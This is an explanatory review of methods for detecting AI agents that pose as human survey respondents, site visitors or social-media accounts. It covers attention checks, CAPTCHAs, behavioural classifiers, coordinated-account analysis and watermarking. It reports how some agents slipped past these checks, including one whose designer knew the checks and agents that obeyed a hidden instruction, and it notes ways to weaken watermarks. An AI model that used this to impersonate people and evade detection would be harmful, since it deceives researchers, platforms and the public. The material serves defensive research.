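Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, ran 20 standard attention checks 300 times each on an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini. The agent made ten errors in 6,000 trials. It also declined 97.7% of tasks meant to expose superhuman ability, such as reciting the US Constitution. But most of the trials didn't test how the agent typed, because Westwood generated the answers without the software that enters them into a web page.

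In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested 12 checks for AI agents on 211 people who took a survey in person and on several kinds of agent. They kept the five checks that caught many agents and almost no people. They rejected some others because more than 16% of the people failed them.

| Respondents | Failed at least one of the five checks |
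|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Commercial agents with simple instructions | 100% |
| Agents by experts who had not seen the survey | 100% |
| Agent by an expert who knew the checks | 0% (four checks only) |
| Prolific, a survey platform | 6.0% |
| MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks | 41.0% |

The best check flagged text entered too quickly, too evenly or with too few keystrokes. None of the 211 people failed it. The only agent to pass it without human help was the one whose designer knew the checks. That agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. The cost would deter someone who fills in surveys for money, but perhaps not someone who wants to influence a poll. Westwood calculates that between 10 and 52 false responses could have changed which candidate led in national polls before the 2024 US election.

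In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining an account on a platform that tracks identity, devices and behaviour over many surveys. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that supports their view. Prolific's checker flagged all 125 surveys completed by agents and none of the 124 completed by people. It then flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk.

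The checker raised no false alarms in 124 surveys, but its actual false positive rate could still be up to about 3%, so the few flags at the 12 companies could all be errors. It could also have missed agents unlike the five in the test. Westwood objected that outside researchers can't examine the checker.

Unusual behaviour can also come from people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes apparent bots that turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the payment. Copying and pasting is a fairly reliable sign of language-model use, according to *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), but people using a chatbot in another window also paste. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or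 paste on a page with an open-ended question.

### CAPTCHAs and browsing agents

Google's reCAPTCHA v3 runs in the background, without showing a puzzle, and scores each visit from 0 (probably a bot) to 1 (probably a person). In early 2026, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues had nine agents each complete the same survey 40 times (*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, 2026). reCAPTCHA flagged two of the agents on every run, three on none, and the other four on between 8% and 60% of runs. A Cloudflare bot-detection service flagged none of the 360 runs.

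Detectors that examine behaviour more closely do much better. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded seven browsing agents and 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test website. A classifier that used typing, scrolling and pointer movement distinguished the agents from one another and from humans with an F1 score of 0.999. The students moved the pointer continuously, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to each target. Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only Manus, probably because that agent identifies itself.

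When the researchers trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser details such as screen size and fonts brought it back to at least 0.93, although those details may partly identify the machines used in the study. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined behaviour with details of the network connection and separated six agents, people and ordinary web crawlers with 100% accuracy.

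Both classifiers were tested on the same agents they were trained on. Their scores are therefore comparable to those of a text detector tested on the model version it was trained on, which are also nearly perfect. The classifiers' scores don't show how well they would work on a new agent.

The behaviour that identifies an agent often comes from the software around the model. Five of the agents in the study by Rilla and colleagues used the same browser extension with five different models, from small open ones to GPT-4o. Their median times to fill in a short text box were all between 3.0 and 3.6 seconds. All five followed the same hidden instruction on every run, while the four agents with other software never did. These traces remained when the model changed, but an update to the extension could remove them in a day. A detector that relies on such traces will go out of date when the software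 changes, so the estimated risk of 10% per model release for text detectors doesn't apply to it.

### Account histories and coordinated accounts

Account monitoring requires an account's current user to differ from its owner, but doesn't require AI to differ from people in general. Kang and colleagues describe a study by Crichton and colleagues of more than 150,000 people over two years, in which browsing habits were highly distinctive and changed slowly over months. Combined with browser details, these habits identified individuals among 100,000 users with an F1 of 0.869.

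An agent that imitated an average person perfectly could still stand out against such a history. But the study covered only people, and there appears to be no comparable public test of agents that take over accounts. The method also can't work when an agent has run the account from the start, because there is no human history to compare it with. It will raise false alarms when owners let their own agents shop or book travel for them.

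Searches for coordinated accounts compare accounts with each other. According to Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2024), in *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*, large influence campaigns used to be easy to detect because their accounts repeated exact text, had inconsistent personas and rarely had real exchanges with other users. Paying human operators to avoid these signs was too expensive. Language models can produce varied posts and consistent personas cheaply, so the signs are becoming less useful.

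Checking posts one by one for machine-written text is a poor substitute. Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues trained detectors on 500-character news posts written by three open models. The detectors also worked on text from three chat models not used in training, but those trained with CNN's human-written articles failed on the BBC's. On a social network where people write most of the posts, if a detector often mistakes unfamiliar human writing for machine text, most of the posts it flags would be human-written.

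Patterns across accounts can be clear even when no single account looks suspicious. Suppose 1,000 accounts each have a 1% chance of posting about a topic in a given hour. If they act independently, about ten will post, with a standard deviation of about three. If one operator controls 50 of them and has them all post in that hour, the total will be about 60. Chance would almost never produce that many, so the total would be suspicious even if each post were indistinguishable from a person's.

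However, real users don't post independently, because news makes thousands of them post at once. An investigator therefore needs to know how much genuine users' posting coincides around similar events. The total alone also doesn't show which 50 accounts to remove.

### How far the text findings carry over

Four conditions affect whether these checks will lose and regain accuracy as text detectors do. Developers can retrain a check if they have labelled examples of new AI, and visible errors help them see when retraining is needed. Observing more behaviour before each decision provides more evidence, but an actor who gains by appearing human has a reason to remove that evidence.

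| Check | Labelled examples of new AI | Whether errors come to light | Behaviour per decision | Gain from appearing human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey screening | Quick, by running new agents through the survey | Rarely, as respondents are anonymous | One questionnaire | Payment or influence |
| CAPTCHAs and bot detection | Quick for public agents, slow for private ones | Blocked people may complain, but missed agents go unnoticed | Seconds to minutes | Access to the site |
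| Account monitoring | Slow, as confirmed cases are rare | Often, if the owner notices | Weeks or months | Large for an intruder, small for the owner's own agent |
| Searches for coordinated accounts | Slow, as each case needs an investigation | Rarely | Many accounts over weeks | The campaign depends on it |

Survey screening and bot detection most resemble text detection, because a company can run each new public agent through its own system on the day of release and retrain within days. Nobody can generate realistic examples on demand for the other two checks, so a failure there could last much longer than the ten weeks Pangram took to correct its failure on GPT-5.4.

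The incentive to appear human is stronger here than it usually is for text. Most commercial agents don't try to hide, and those tested in *A Penny for Your Prompts* often identified themselves as AI. But when someone tries to disguise an agent, the checks can lose their accuracy without any new model, as happened when an agent's designer knew the survey's checks. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers vary their checks so that nobody can prepare for them.

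Westwood argues that checks based on the weaknesses of particular models are "likely to be fleeting", because the models improve so quickly. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria also expect behavioural differences to narrow as developers make agents more humanlike. The usual reply is that an AI system that can pass as human once may still be detectable over many actions. Theory supports this, because even a small difference becomes detectable with enough independent samples.

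The best direct test of this reply partly supports it. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, had agents imitate real respondents to three surveys from before 2020. The best existing text detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.61. The researchers then scored each respondent's full set of answers on the length of the shortest answer, the variation in length, the number of questions answered and how similar the answers were to the questions. In one survey, agents typically answered ten open questions, while people answered two.

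This raised the average AUROC to 0.75, and the TPR at 1% FPR from 4.5% to 15.5%. The AUROC fell to 0.66 either when half the questions were removed or when the agents' instructions targeted the features being measured. Observing more behaviour helped, but the method still missed most agents at 1% FPR.

Seeing more behaviour doesn't help a judge who looks for the wrong things. Hager and colleagues found that accuracy did not rise steadily as conversations got longer. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found that length had no significant effect on people's ability to tell a human group discussion from a simulated one. An agent's successive actions also depend on each other, like the sentences of a document, so a hundred clicks may provide little more evidence than ten.

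The reply is more convincing for groups of accounts. A thousand copies of one system may resemble each other more than a thousand people do, even if each copy behaves just as a person would. That similarity comes from their shared origin, so it would remain unless the operator made the copies as varied and independent as real people. Doing so would also make it harder for the accounts to push one message together.

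### Checks that need no natural difference

Some checks add a mark or record on purpose, so they don't depend on AI being unlike people. A text watermark, such as Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, slightly biases the choice of words in a way that only someone with a secret key can detect. In a simplified version, the key and the last few tokens determine a random score of 0 or 1 for every possible next token. The model draws two tokens from its usual probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie. In ordinary text, about half the tokens score 1. In watermarked text, the share is

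$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{4}(1-c)$$

where $c$ is the chance that both draws give the same token. If $c$ is 0.5, the share is 62.5%. At a 1% FPR, a checker would then catch about 89% of 200-token passages but only about a quarter of 50-token ones. If the text is so predictable that $c$ is 0.9, the checker would catch only about 5% of the 200-token passages. SynthID-Text uses many rounds of such contests per token, which makes the signal stronger, but it also works less well on short or predictable text.

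Averaged over possible keys, this watermarking procedure leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged, so it can work on text that would otherwise be indistinguishable from human writing. The model's developer must add the watermark, and someone with the key must run the check. The check can't identify text from models without a watermark, and people who run open models themselves can leave the watermark out. Thorough rewriting also weakens it.

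A signed provenance record describes a file's origin and edits and carries a cryptographic signature that anyone can verify. Changing the file or the record invalidates the signature. Every tool used to create or edit the file must support the system, and copying the text into another document leaves the record behind. Readers therefore can't infer who wrote a text from a missing record.

Web Bot Auth applies the same idea to browsing agents, which sign their requests to prove which service they belong to. This prevents one agent from posing as another, but taking part is voluntary, so an unsigned visitor could be a person or an agent. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria list four of their seven agents as examples of those that did not take part.

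A provider could settle some cases by keeping its models' outputs and searching them for the disputed text. It would have to cooperate and store private conversations for a long time, and someone would have to ask every provider whose model might have written the text. Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues note that providers can't monitor open models that people run on their own computers.

Identity verification requires evidence, such as an official document, that a real person is behind an account. This makes it expensive to create many fake accounts, however well the AI imitates people. Zhang and colleagues report that the survey platforms with low failure rates had enrolment procedures that seemed to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. Westwood points out that such checks raise privacy concerns, especially in surveys on sensitive subjects, and that a verified person can still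 start a survey and let an agent finish it.
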